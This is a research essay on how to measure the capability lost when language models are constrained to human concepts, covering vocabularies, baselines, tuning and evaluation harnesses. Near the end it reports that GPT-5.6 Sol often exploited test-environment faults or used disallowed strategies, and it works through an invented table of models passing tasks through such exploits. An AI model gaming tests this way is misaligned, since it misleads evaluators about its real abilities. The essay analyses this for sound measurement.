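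Another policy is to let the vocabulary grow by a stated rule, which tests whether people can keep up with newer models by learning new concepts. Researchers have to set the rule before anyone sees the results, and it has to specify where new terms come from, how many each generation may add, and what evidence shows that people understand them. Without a cap on new terms, the list could become so long that the model would perform just as well with meaningless concepts.

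The remaining policy is to use the best vocabulary available at each date. This measures how much capability a developer would lose by constraining a model now, which is the figure to use when deciding whether to build one. It is a poor basis for a trend, since it mixes changes in the models with changes in the vocabulary.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* predicts that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people. It allows that models may have come to share more of our concepts while they were approaching human performance, but argues that a superhuman system must by definition do things people don't yet know how to do. The paper does not test this argument with measurements. If the prediction is right, the capability cost should rise across generations when the vocabulary is frozen. Measuring it again with a growing vocabulary would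 show how much of that rise people can offset by learning new concepts.

### Separating the model from the vocabulary

In this invented example, researchers constrain an old model and a new model, each once with an old vocabulary and once with a new one. The table gives the four cost multipliers.

| | Old vocabulary | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| New model | 2.1 | 1.4 |

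If developers report each model with the concept vocabulary of its time, the published capability cost falls from 1.5 to 1.4, but only because the vocabulary improved. With the old vocabulary throughout, the cost rises from 1.5 to 2.1, and with the new one throughout, it rises from 1.3 to 1.4.

Since multipliers are ratios, the published change splits into two factors. Write m(model, vocabulary) for each entry in the table:

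m(new, new) / m(old, old) = [m(new, old) / m(old, old)] × [m(new, new) / m(new, old)]

0.93 = 1.40 × 0.67

The model effect is 1.40, because moving to the new model with the old vocabulary raises the multiplier by 40 percent. The vocabulary effect is 0.67, because switching the new model to the new vocabulary then cuts the multiplier by a third.

The split depends on the order of the changes. If the vocabulary changes before the model, the vocabulary effect is 0.87 and the model effect is 1.08, and their product is again 0.93. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation while the basket of goods is changing. One of their remedies is to take the geometric mean of the two answers, which here gives a model effect of 1.23 and a vocabulary effect of 0.76.

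The average is convenient, but researchers should publish all four multipliers because the difference between the two splits is informative. The new vocabulary lowers the old model's multiplier by 13 percent and the new model's by 33 percent, so the added terms seem to cover ideas that matter more for the new model's performance.

One of the four entries will often be missing, usually the new model with the old vocabulary, because it requires an expensive training run with a list nobody plans to use again. Researchers can estimate it by running both vocabularies on the same model, which here is the old one. The old model's multiplier is 1.5 with the old vocabulary and 1.3 with the new one. The new model's multiplier with the new vocabulary is 1.4, so the estimate for the missing entry is 1.4 × 1.5/1.3, or 1.62.

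The true value is 2.1, so the linked estimate has the right direction but captures only about a fifth of the increase. It is too low because the method assumes that the new vocabulary helps both models equally. A smaller model trained with the new recipe would be a better link, and two such models of different sizes would show whether the ratio changes with scale. Researchers can chain links over several generations, but if they always link through the older model and each new vocabulary suits the newest models best, every link will understate the rise.

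The differences are also hard to measure. At the second generation's point on the invented scaling curve used earlier, multipliers of 1.3 and 1.4 correspond to losses only about 0.004 nats apart. Random variation between training runs could easily be larger, so each constrained model needs several runs. The baselines don't use concepts, so one baseline curve per generation is enough for both vocabularies.

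### What has to stay frozen

A concept vocabulary consists of a list of names and a procedure for deciding which passages each name applies to. Atlas, the system that Madsen and colleagues built to supply Guide Labs' concepts, involves many choices about both.

The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged the passages with about 500 million free-form phrases, 14 million of them distinct. The researchers grouped these phrases by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were not coherent enough. A language model then named each remaining cluster and described it in one sentence. Finally, the researchers merged near-duplicates in several passes and added 126 labels for matters such as tone, which brought the total to 33,732 concepts.

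That total depends partly on their settings. They chose 80,000 clusters because coherence levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000. They lowered the similarity threshold for merging from 0.95 to 0.85 over three passes, and a different final threshold would have produced a longer or shorter list from the same documents. The balance of subjects also depends on the documents, and 38 percent of the concepts come from science.

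One rule for growing the vocabulary could be to repeat this procedure on new documents with the same settings and language models. If a newer model did the tagging, it might introduce categories that people don't use.

The number of entries in a vocabulary is a poor measure of how much a model can express with it. Madsen and colleagues contrast Atlas with an earlier dictionary of 40,000 concepts, built from the most frequent words in a collection of English texts. That dictionary is longer than Atlas, but single words can't capture topics that run over several sentences or the specialised ideas of a field.

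The researchers trained a smaller model, the annotator, and used it to assign concepts to about 11 billion passages of training text. On passages the annotator had not seen in training, a language model rated the relevance of its choices at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Concepts derived directly from the original tags had averaged 3.50. A later annotator might apply the same concept names more accurately, which would give the constrained model better-defined concepts to learn and could change the measured loss of capability. Researchers who keep the vocabulary fixed therefore need to keep the annotator fixed too. If that isn't practical, they should keep a large sample of labelled passages and report how often the old and new annotators agree.

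### How a frozen list penalises small models

Freezing everything can still produce a false trend if the models differ in size. Guide Labs used the same 33,732 concepts for its smallest and largest models, and the concept module takes up most of a small model but very little of a large one. The table shows four of the nine network sizes that Madsen and colleagues list. The last column uses their formula to compare each network's training compute with and without the module.

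| Network | Parameters without the module | Parameters in the module | Module's share of the total | Compute per token, relative to the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 9.2 million | 74 million | 89% | 2.9 |
| 85M | 87 million | 104 million | 55% | 1.5 |
| 800M | 780 million | 174 million | 18% | 1.14 |
| 5B | 5.7 billion | 313 million | 5% | 1.04 |

If the module had no effect on how well the network predicts text, an ordinary network of the smallest size would reach the same loss with about a third of the compute, so the cost multiplier would be at least 2.9. At the largest size in the table, it would be at least 1.04. The multiplier could therefore fall by nearly two thirds just because the module's share of the compute shrinks.

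The labelled concepts account for less than a third of the module's parameters in the smallest model. They use about 22 million parameters and the unlabelled concepts use about 52 million, based on the dimensions that Madsen and colleagues give. But the researchers set the number of unlabelled concepts at three times the number of labelled ones, so the length of the list of human concepts determines both figures.

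Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which they call a "fixed-library bias". They say it raises the losses of the smallest constrained models and makes the improvement with compute look steeper than it is. Adding the module changes their fitted loss exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. If there is no loss floor, those exponents imply that the cost multiplier falls by about 44 percent for next-token models and 71 percent for diffusion models over the constrained runs' thirtyfold range of compute.

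The fitted loss floors also suggest the bias. For next-token models, the floor is 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it. The bias is a more likely explanation for this gap than constrained models eventually predicting text better than unconstrained ones.

The shrinking overhead could hide a slow rise in the amount of capability lost to human-concept constraints. This weakens Guide Labs' claim that the loss doesn't grow with scale, though it doesn't prove that the loss is growing.

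Researchers could reduce the bias by reporting each multiplier with and without the module's own compute. They could also leave out any model in which the module adds more than 10 percent to the compute per token, although that would leave only the three largest of the nine sizes.

A more informative remedy is to give smaller models shorter lists drawn from the full one. Steerling-8B has about eight labelled concepts for each number in its hidden state. At the same ratio, the smallest network would get about 2,600 concepts instead of 33,732. Vocabulary size would then vary with model size, so researchers would have to train at least one medium-sized model twice, once with the full list and once with a shorter one, to separate the two effects as in the invented example.

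### Whether larger models need larger vocabularies

A frozen list might also become too short as models grow. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which found that larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so adding entries reduced the error more slowly.

Progress was slow even for a single model. The researchers fitted a formula for GPT-4 that relates the error to the number of dictionary entries, n, and the number of active features. With 32 active features, it simplifies to roughly

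error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average internal state. Halving the second term takes about 71 times as many entries, and no number of entries removes the first. If human concepts behaved in the same way, a library of 33,732 would have to grow to about 2.4 million to halve the part of the error that more concepts can fix. Nobody could learn that many.

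These numbers may not apply to human vocabularies, since the autoencoder's features didn't have to mean anything to people. The limit on active features may also matter more than the length of the list. According to the same formula, raising the limit from 32 to 64 reduces the error of a 131,072-entry dictionary as much as making it four times longer.

The paper also warns against comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes, because a longer dictionary is a looser bottleneck and makes a low error easier to achieve. An infinitely long dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible state, which would let it rebuild each state perfectly with one active feature without explaining anything.

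A 2026 result suggests that adding entries to the vocabulary doesn't always help. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B. With the same number of active features, the larger dictionary recovered the model's performance less reliably for the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The researchers suggest that it split stable features into narrower, less consistent ones.

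At Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled concepts in a model of about 1 billion parameters from three times the number of labelled concepts to five times, or from about 101,000 to 169,000. They found no gain on any metric, probably because the residual channel already carried most of what the concepts missed, so extra concepts would have added little.

Neither experiment varied model size along with dictionary size, so they don't contradict OpenAI's finding. A direct test would train constrained models of at least three sizes with vocabularies of, say, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 human concepts, each list containing the shorter ones. With the bypasses closed, researchers could see how long the list has to be at each model size to keep the cost multiplier constant.

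### When a new term counts as a human concept

A growing vocabulary needs a standard for admitting new terms, since anyone can name a pattern in a network. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* notes that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. It argues that a successful new word must be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. The concept should also be just beyond what the learner already understands, so that they can learn it with help.

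The paper also answers the objection that existing words are enough because people can use them to describe any new concept at length. It accepts that this may be possible, but argues that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can be combined with others to form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

This objection matters for measuring the capability cost. If a new term merely abbreviates a combination of five old concepts, the model can express that combination using one of its permitted active concepts instead of five. This loosens the constraint even though people understand no more than they did before. Researchers should therefore record which new terms are only shorthand.

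In the paper's own experiments, the learner is Gemma, a language model from Google. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it, leaving all existing parameters unchanged. Each training prompt contained the new word and came with a preferred and a rejected answer. One such word made the model much better at writing answers of a requested length.

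Another word stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. On its five-point scale, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average when the prompt asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. This shows that the word affects the model as intended, but not that a person would know what it means.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, gives a reason to keep those two things apart. Hewitt and colleagues had models describe their new words in ordinary language. They checked each description by putting it into a model's prompt and measuring whether it produced the behaviour the word stood for. Some descriptions contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on models. A description can therefore pass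 this check and still mislead a human reader.

Madsen and colleagues tested the Atlas names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in the passages labelled with it. Nine participants saw only these lists, wrote their own names for the concepts, and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, were unsure in 27 percent, and judged 17 percent to be noise.

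For 34 of the concepts, eight participants then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or lower, so the participants weren't approving every plausible-sounding name.

This is good evidence that the method can produce sensible names, but, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't validate every concept in the library. The word lists also came from passages that Atlas had labelled, so the study didn't test what the concepts do inside Steerling-8B. For that, the researchers relied on a language model to compare each name with the tokens that the concept makes more likely. Its average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

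Judging a name is also easier than using the concept. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts had to solve new puzzles, which is a harder test.

### A test of human use

For this measurement, people understand a concept if, after a short lesson, they can tell when the model is using it and predict what happens when someone strengthens it. The test below checks both abilities. The numbers in the test are proposals, and fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values.

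Researchers recruit 20 people with the same background as those who will oversee the model. Each person has one hour to study the term's name, a short description and 30 example passages, each labeled to show whether the concept was active in the model.

Each participant then judges 40 new passages. Half activate the concept, some strongly and some weakly. The other half are near misses, which cover similar subjects but don't activate it. The correct answers have to come from the model's internal state, because comparing against the annotator's labels would only measure whether participants agree with the annotator.

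In the second part, participants see 40 pairs of continuations written by the model. The researchers strengthened the concept for one continuation in each pair, and participants have to identify that continuation. To pass either part, a participant needs at least 30 correct answers out of 40, which someone guessing would get about once in 900 attempts. A term counts as a human concept if at least 15 of the 20 participants pass both parts.

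A second group of 20 spends the same hour studying the same examples and the best description possible in the old vocabulary, but never sees the new term. If this group does equally well, the term is probably shorthand for concepts people already had.

The hour of training has to stay the same from one generation to the next. If later terms took five hours to learn, a growing vocabulary might hold the capability cost steady only because people were studying five times as long. The participants' background has to stay the same too, since a concept that a grandmaster can learn in an hour may be too hard for a club player. With both fixed, the share of new terms that pass is also worth tracking. If it falls, people are finding the models' newer concepts harder to learn, even if the cost multiplier hasn't changed.

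Learning time also suggests a limit on how many terms to add. At an hour each, 1,000 new terms would take one person about 25 weeks of full-time study. If nobody will have that much time, researchers should either set the rule to admit fewer terms or divide the terms among specialists, and report which they did.

If 40 people each spend about two hours on a term, testing 1,000 terms would take about 80,000 hours, while testing a random sample of 100 would take about 8,000. If 80 of the 100 passed, the pass rate for all 1,000 would probably be between 71 and 87 percent. That is precise enough to compare generations, but it doesn't show which of the untested terms would pass.

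A term that fails can stay in the model if it improves predictions, but it then counts as an unlabelled concept even though it has a name. Researchers should remove it along with the other unlabelled concepts when they measure how much capability the model loses under the strictest constraint.

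## Choosing the unconstrained baseline

The capability cost depends on which unconstrained model researchers choose for the comparison. They can take the same network and remove the constraint, train a different network on the same budget, or use a competitor's best product. These comparisons measure different things, so a trend is only meaningful if researchers use the same kind of baseline for every generation.

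### Which question each baseline answers

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same network and training tokens, without the constraint | What does adding the constraint do to this network? |
| Same training compute | How much better could the developer have done on the same training budget? |
| Same number of parameters | What does the constraint cost when memory is the limit? |
| Same training data | What does it cost when data is the limit? |
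| Same compute per answer | What does it cost when users pay the same for each answer? |
| Best model on the market | What does a customer give up by choosing the constrained model today? |

In the first five rows, the baseline should have the same architecture, data sources and training method as the constrained model. For the cost multiplier, each baseline on the compute curve should have a network size suited to its training compute.

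These baselines can differ widely in compute, as they do for Guide Labs' smallest network. Removing its concept module leaves a baseline that does about a third as much computation per token as the constrained model, as described earlier. Matching parameters instead gives an ordinary network nine times as large as that baseline, which does about twice as much computation per token as the constrained model, by the formula that Madsen and colleagues use. For the 5.7-billion-parameter network, both baselines are within 5 percent of the constrained model's compute. Matching parameters would therefore give the smallest baseline a twofold compute advantage that disappears as models grow, which could make the capability cost appear to fall.

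Matching data is a good substitute for matching compute only if the constraint adds little computation per token. The penalty from the sparse bottlenecks that Mack and colleagues trained was noticeably larger when measured in compute than in tokens. Compute per answer matters most for constraints on written reasoning, since readable steps may take more tokens than a denser notation.

### How a change of baseline creates a trend

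In both generations of this invented example, a constrained model needs 1.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss as an unconstrained model trained with the same recipe. The market leader's better recipe needs half as much compute as the shared recipe to reach the same loss in the first generation, and a sixth as much in the second.

| Cost multiplier measured against | First generation | Second generation |
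|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model with the shared recipe | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Market leader | 2.6 | 7.8 |

The capability cost measured against the market leader triples between generations, even though the constraint's effect hasn't changed. Researchers who used the shared recipe as the baseline in the first generation and the market leader in the second would report a sixfold rise, while those who switched the other way would report that the cost had halved.

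The figure of 7.8 helps a customer choose between the two products. But a developer who dropped the constraint would recover only the factor of 1.3, and would have to improve the recipe to recover the rest. A recipe advantage of 6 is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and up to 3 for better data, though they consider the data estimate highly uncertain.

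Training the constrained model and its baseline with the same recipe can also hide part of the constraint's capability cost. If the market leader's advantage comes from a technique that doesn't work with a concept layer, the constraint prevents the developer from using it. Researchers can check this by adding the technique to both models. If the baseline gains more, the difference is part of the capability cost.

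Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. Madsen and colleagues say that diffusion training helps them trace an answer back to the words in the prompt, because the model learns what a missing word looks like. Comparing it only with an unconstrained diffusion model leaves out any capability they gave up by not building a next-token model. To measure that, they would also need a next-token baseline, and they would have to compare test scores because the two kinds of model don't have comparable losses.

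### Reference models in research on algorithmic progress

Research on training methods has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency advantage of transformers over the older LSTMs grows with compute, reaching a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. They estimate a factor of 352 for an early-style transformer at 2023 levels, although this is a long extrapolation from small models.

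One example is a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. The method is the same throughout the series, and the gain over LSTMs grows only because LSTMs improve more slowly with compute than transformers do.

Suppose each model in that series also had a concept constraint with a true multiplier of 1.3. Compared with an LSTM baseline, the constrained models would seem to improve more than fourfold in three years, and a reader might conclude that the constraint's penalty was shrinking. The multiplier would stay at 1.3 if the baseline were the same mixture-of-experts models without the constraint.

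Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency trends must be measured against a fixed reference algorithm. For human-concept constraints, researchers should fix the rule for choosing the baseline, so that each generation's baseline is that generation's recipe with the constraint removed. If they used one old model as the baseline for every generation, they would count improvements in the recipe as reductions in the capability cost.

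Both the recipe and the compute usually change between generations. Researchers can separate the two effects by also training the old constrained recipe and its baseline with the new compute. If the multiplier is 1.3 for the old recipe with the old compute, 1.5 for the old recipe with the new compute, and 1.6 for the new recipe with the new compute, most of the rise comes from the change in compute.

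### Equal tuning

Researchers can use the same recipe for both models and still tune one better than the other. They often tune the newer method more carefully and copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much this matters for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately by changing one setting at a time until no change helped.

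"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models. If poor tuning made the baseline half as fast, a constraint with a true multiplier of 1.3 would appear to have a multiplier of 0.65.

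A comparison using identical settings can still be unfair, because the best settings for one method may be poor for another. Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. In Guide Labs' scaling study, Madsen and colleagues used one peak learning rate for every model size, with and without concepts. The concept module adds several training objectives, so the best rate may differ between models with and without it, and a fixed rate could favour either. Gundlach and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate for each type of model and fitted a curve relating it to model size. Researchers studying concept constraints should do the same, put equal effort into tuning both models, and publish the settings they tried.

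### The nesting check

Researchers can catch some of these errors with a simple logical test. If the baseline can represent every set of predictions that the constrained model can, the lowest loss it could reach is no higher than the constrained model's. The true cost therefore can't be negative if both models are equally well trained.

The baseline needs enough capacity for this to hold. A concept module with millions of parameters may do useful computation that the bare network can't reproduce. If so, the baseline needs extra layers or a larger network. No extra capacity is needed when Steerling-8B's residual channel is open, because the channel restores the full hidden state.

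A measured negative cost has three likely explanations:

- Noise. Researchers should repeat both runs with different random starting points.
- Unequal tuning. This includes a baseline that memorises a small data set and then does badly on new text, while the constraint happens to prevent memorisation. A baseline with ordinary safeguards against memorisation should get most of the same benefit.
- Extra information, such as labels that only the constrained model received.

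If none of these explains the result, researchers can copy the constrained model, remove the constraint without changing its predictions, and continue training. The copy starts with the same loss and should improve if the constraint was limiting performance. The extra training counts towards the copy's compute, so the constrained model should get the same amount of extra training.

The check also applies to fitted curves. Guide Labs' fitted loss floor for next-token models fails it because the floor is lower with the concept module than without it. The 90 percent intervals overlap slightly (1.52 to 1.93 nats without the module, 0.49 to 1.59 with it), so noise may explain part of the difference, in addition to the bias against the smallest constrained models described earlier.

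### A baseline with the same labels

Concept labels give a model information that ordinary training text doesn't state explicitly. They may help a network learn useful distinctions even if its predictions don't have to pass through the concepts. A constrained model trained with labels therefore differs from a baseline trained without them in both its training information and its bottleneck, and the benefit of the labels can hide some of the capability lost to the bottleneck.

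The remedy is a label-matched baseline, an ordinary network trained to predict the concept labels as a side task while its main output uses the full internal state. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), an early paper on the method, includes such a model and calls it "multitask". The table gives its errors on two image tasks and those of two models trained without concept labels.

| Model | Concept labels | Bottleneck layer | Error on first task | Error on second task |
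|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | No | No | 0.443 | 0.173 |
| Standard | No | Yes | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The paper describes its human-concept bottlenecks as comparable to the standard model, so they seem to lose almost no capability by that measure. They would generally look worse against a baseline that had the concept labels, such as the multitask model, whose errors are about 4 percent lower than the standard model's on the first task and about 7 percent lower on the second. The improvement on the second task is well outside the variation between repeated runs.

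*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Multitask models predicted driving actions more accurately than the bottleneck model did, especially when they used local details of the image. The paper warns that the results are not directly comparable.

In the protein study, concept labels may also explain part of the bottleneck model's 0.65-nat lead at the smallest size over LBSTER, which had no concept information. Ismail and colleagues also trained two types of model that take concept values as inputs, on the same sequences and concepts. At 24 million parameters, the bottleneck model's loss was 0.06 nats below one and 0.05 nats above the other. At 150 million, it was above both, by 0.20 and 0.16 nats.

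These differences probably overstate the cost, because the other two models received some true concept values during the test, while the bottleneck model had to predict them. A label-matched baseline would use labels only in training. The comparison still shows that most of the 0.65-nat lead disappears when the other models have the same data and concept information.

For Guide Labs, the labels could matter even more because another language model originally produced them from the text. The unconstrained models in the company's scaling study have no concept labels, and none of the design tests that Madsen and colleagues report adds a label-matched baseline. They could easily build one by keeping the concept detector as a side task and always sending the network's hidden state directly to the output layer.

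### The learned-concept control

A label-matched baseline measures the total capability loss from the bottleneck. Part of that loss may come from passing information through a narrow layer, and the rest from requiring the layer to use human concepts. A learned-concept control separates the two effects by using a bottleneck of the same size and sparsity without restricting which concepts the model learns.

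The control should have the same number of concepts as the human-concept model, the same limit on how many can be active, and the same precision in their strengths. It should also predict the human labels as a side task, so that both models have the same supervision. Researchers must close the residual channel in both models, or they will learn little about either set of concepts from the comparison. The nesting check applies here too. Since the control could in principle learn the human concepts, it is probably badly trained if the human-concept model does better.

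In an invented example, the cost multipliers relative to a label-matched baseline are:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned-concept control | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Human-concept bottleneck | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The total capability cost stays at 1.8, but better engineering has reduced the cost of the bottleneck while the cost of requiring human concepts has risen. If bottleneck engineering stopped improving, the total might start to rise. The AlphaZero argument, that stronger models rely more on concepts people lack, is a prediction about the ratio in the last row.

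The standard model in *Concept Bottleneck Models* is a small published example of this control. It keeps the bottleneck layer but isn't trained to match the human concepts. On the paper's two tasks, its errors are almost the same as those of the model without a bottleneck, so the layer itself hardly reduced performance.

Two recent papers on classification make related comparisons. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) applied the same selection procedure to concepts taken from an image network's internal states, concepts written by a language model, and a standard list of words. The network's own concepts performed best. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of learned concepts that reproduce an unconstrained network's decisions, and reports accuracy equal to or higher than that network's. An automated system names the concepts, but the paper leaves checking those names to future work.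 Until they are checked, the result shows that a small learned vocabulary can be enough for these tasks, but not that a human one can.

No published study appears to have trained a language model with human concepts alongside a matching control with learned concepts. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 and the sparse bottlenecks by Mack and colleagues had no human-concept version. Guide Labs could make this comparison by training its concept module once with human concepts and once with the concept objective off, keeping the residual closed both times. In the second run, it would also have to stop feeding the correct labels into the module.

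### Steerling-8B and its open competitors

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests, about 11 percent lower in relative terms than the other models' average of 57.8 percent. It scored 3.4 points higher than LLaMA2 7B and 15.7 points lower than OLMo 2 7B.

This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can still reach a useful level of performance with a concept module that has an open residual channel. That was uncertain because earlier concept-bottleneck models were much smaller.

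The comparison can't isolate the cost of the constraint, because the models differ in other ways too. Some of these differences make Steerling-8B look worse. It had less compute, and a change in the training schedule hid too many words late in training. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before later training restored it. An unconstrained diffusion model with the same schedule might have had the same problem.

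Other differences make Steerling-8B look better. The data mixture in its final phase of training had much more mathematics, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 percent. LLaMA2 7B scores 13.1 and DeepSeek 7B scores 17.4. Without GSM8K, both models have a higher average than Steerling-8B, by 1.2 and 1.7 points. Its lead over them therefore depends on mathematics, where its training data had a large effect.

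After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6 percent on six tests, while five of the same competitors average 45.4 percent. That is a relative shortfall of 26 percent, compared with 10 percent against the same five before tuning. But the two sets of tests differ, and the developers used different tuning methods, so the wider gap may have nothing to do with the constraint. Most of the competitors' scores also come from their developers' reports or other papers, which may have used different prompts and scoring rules.

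A matched comparison would require training Steerling-8B's network on the same data and schedule, but without the concept module. Steerling-8B's main training phase took about 161,000 GPU-hours. One baseline with the same compute and another with half as much would together take roughly 240,000 GPU-hours, which would be enough to estimate a multiplier between 1 and 2.

The company's smaller runs already come closer to a matched comparison. The constrained models use about 1, 3, 11 and 31 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while the baselines range from 0.6 to 10 × 10¹⁹. At the highest compute level, one of these baselines can match the constrained model's loss only if the multiplier is at least 3. Measuring a lower multiplier would require Guide Labs to train a larger baseline. The second and third levels are more useful because the baselines cover multipliers of about 1 to 5 and 1.1 to 18, respectively.

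## Eliciting both systems equally

A test score depends on elicitation (prompting, tools, thinking time and fine-tuning) as well as on what the model can do. Suppose a baseline scores 60 percent on a test and a constrained model scores 55. Engineers then spend a year building better tools for ordinary models, and with those tools the baseline scores 70 percent and the constrained model scores 57. The capability cost appears to grow from 5 points to 13, although neither model has changed.

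Unequal elicitation effort will usually favour the baseline, because far more people work with ordinary models than with constrained ones. But a team may put more effort into its own constrained model, as it may with training settings.

### How elicitation changes a score

Using the same prompt for both models can put one at a disadvantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) found that adding worked examples to a question consistently lowered the scores of the reasoning model R1. Many other models do better with examples, so a shared prompt that included them would handicap R1.

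A constrained model with no concepts for particular numbers might fail at long division but could still pass the problem to a calculator, so its capability cost might be much smaller with tools than without. Tools that engineers designed around the baseline could instead increase the cost.

Thinking time is the amount a model may write before it answers. Capping it hurts a model that has to explain itself in full sentences more than one that can use terse notes.

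Fine-tuning also varies in quality, which may be why Steerling-8B fell further behind its competitors after instruction tuning.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. A harness is the software that shows the game to a model and carries out its moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort:

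| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

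With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why this matters with results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in settings that make its models look better, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

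If a laboratory tested a constrained model with the Standard harness and its baseline with the Provider Adapter, it could report a capability cost of 37 points even if the two models were identical. Mismatched harnesses also inflated a comparison between generations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the gain was 55 points instead of 92.

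The effect of thinking time also depends on the harness. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 with the Provider Adapter. Researchers therefore can't assume that the best setting for one part of the elicitation will still be best after they change another part. The Provider Adapter scores are also too close to the test's maximum to show much about a constraint's effect.

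The 37 points don't measure how much capability a readability constraint removes, although the Standard harness resembles one because whatever the model remembers has to pass through visible notes. The harness discards reasoning whether or not a person could have followed it, and the remaining notes aren't always easy to read. Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a change to one of the game's mechanisms.

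ARC Prize now reports results from both its Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and its Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the features its developer built for it. Allowing those features is the fairer way to measure capability cost, as long as the constrained model gets equally good support. If its developers have never built a way to condense its history, researchers should also report the minimal-interface result, because otherwise the lack of that feature would be counted as an effect of the constraint.

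### One set of attempts with three scoring rules

Testers can also change a result by how they score the model's finished attempts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

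METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the exploits removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

The scoring rule affects a comparison between a baseline and a constrained model whenever one exploits the tests more than the other. Suppose each model attempts 100 tasks. The baseline solves 50 properly and passes 20 more by exploiting faults in the tests, while the constrained model solves 48 properly and passes 4 more through exploits.

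| Treatment of exploits | Baseline | Constrained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| Leave out | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Count as successes | 70% | 52% | 18 points |

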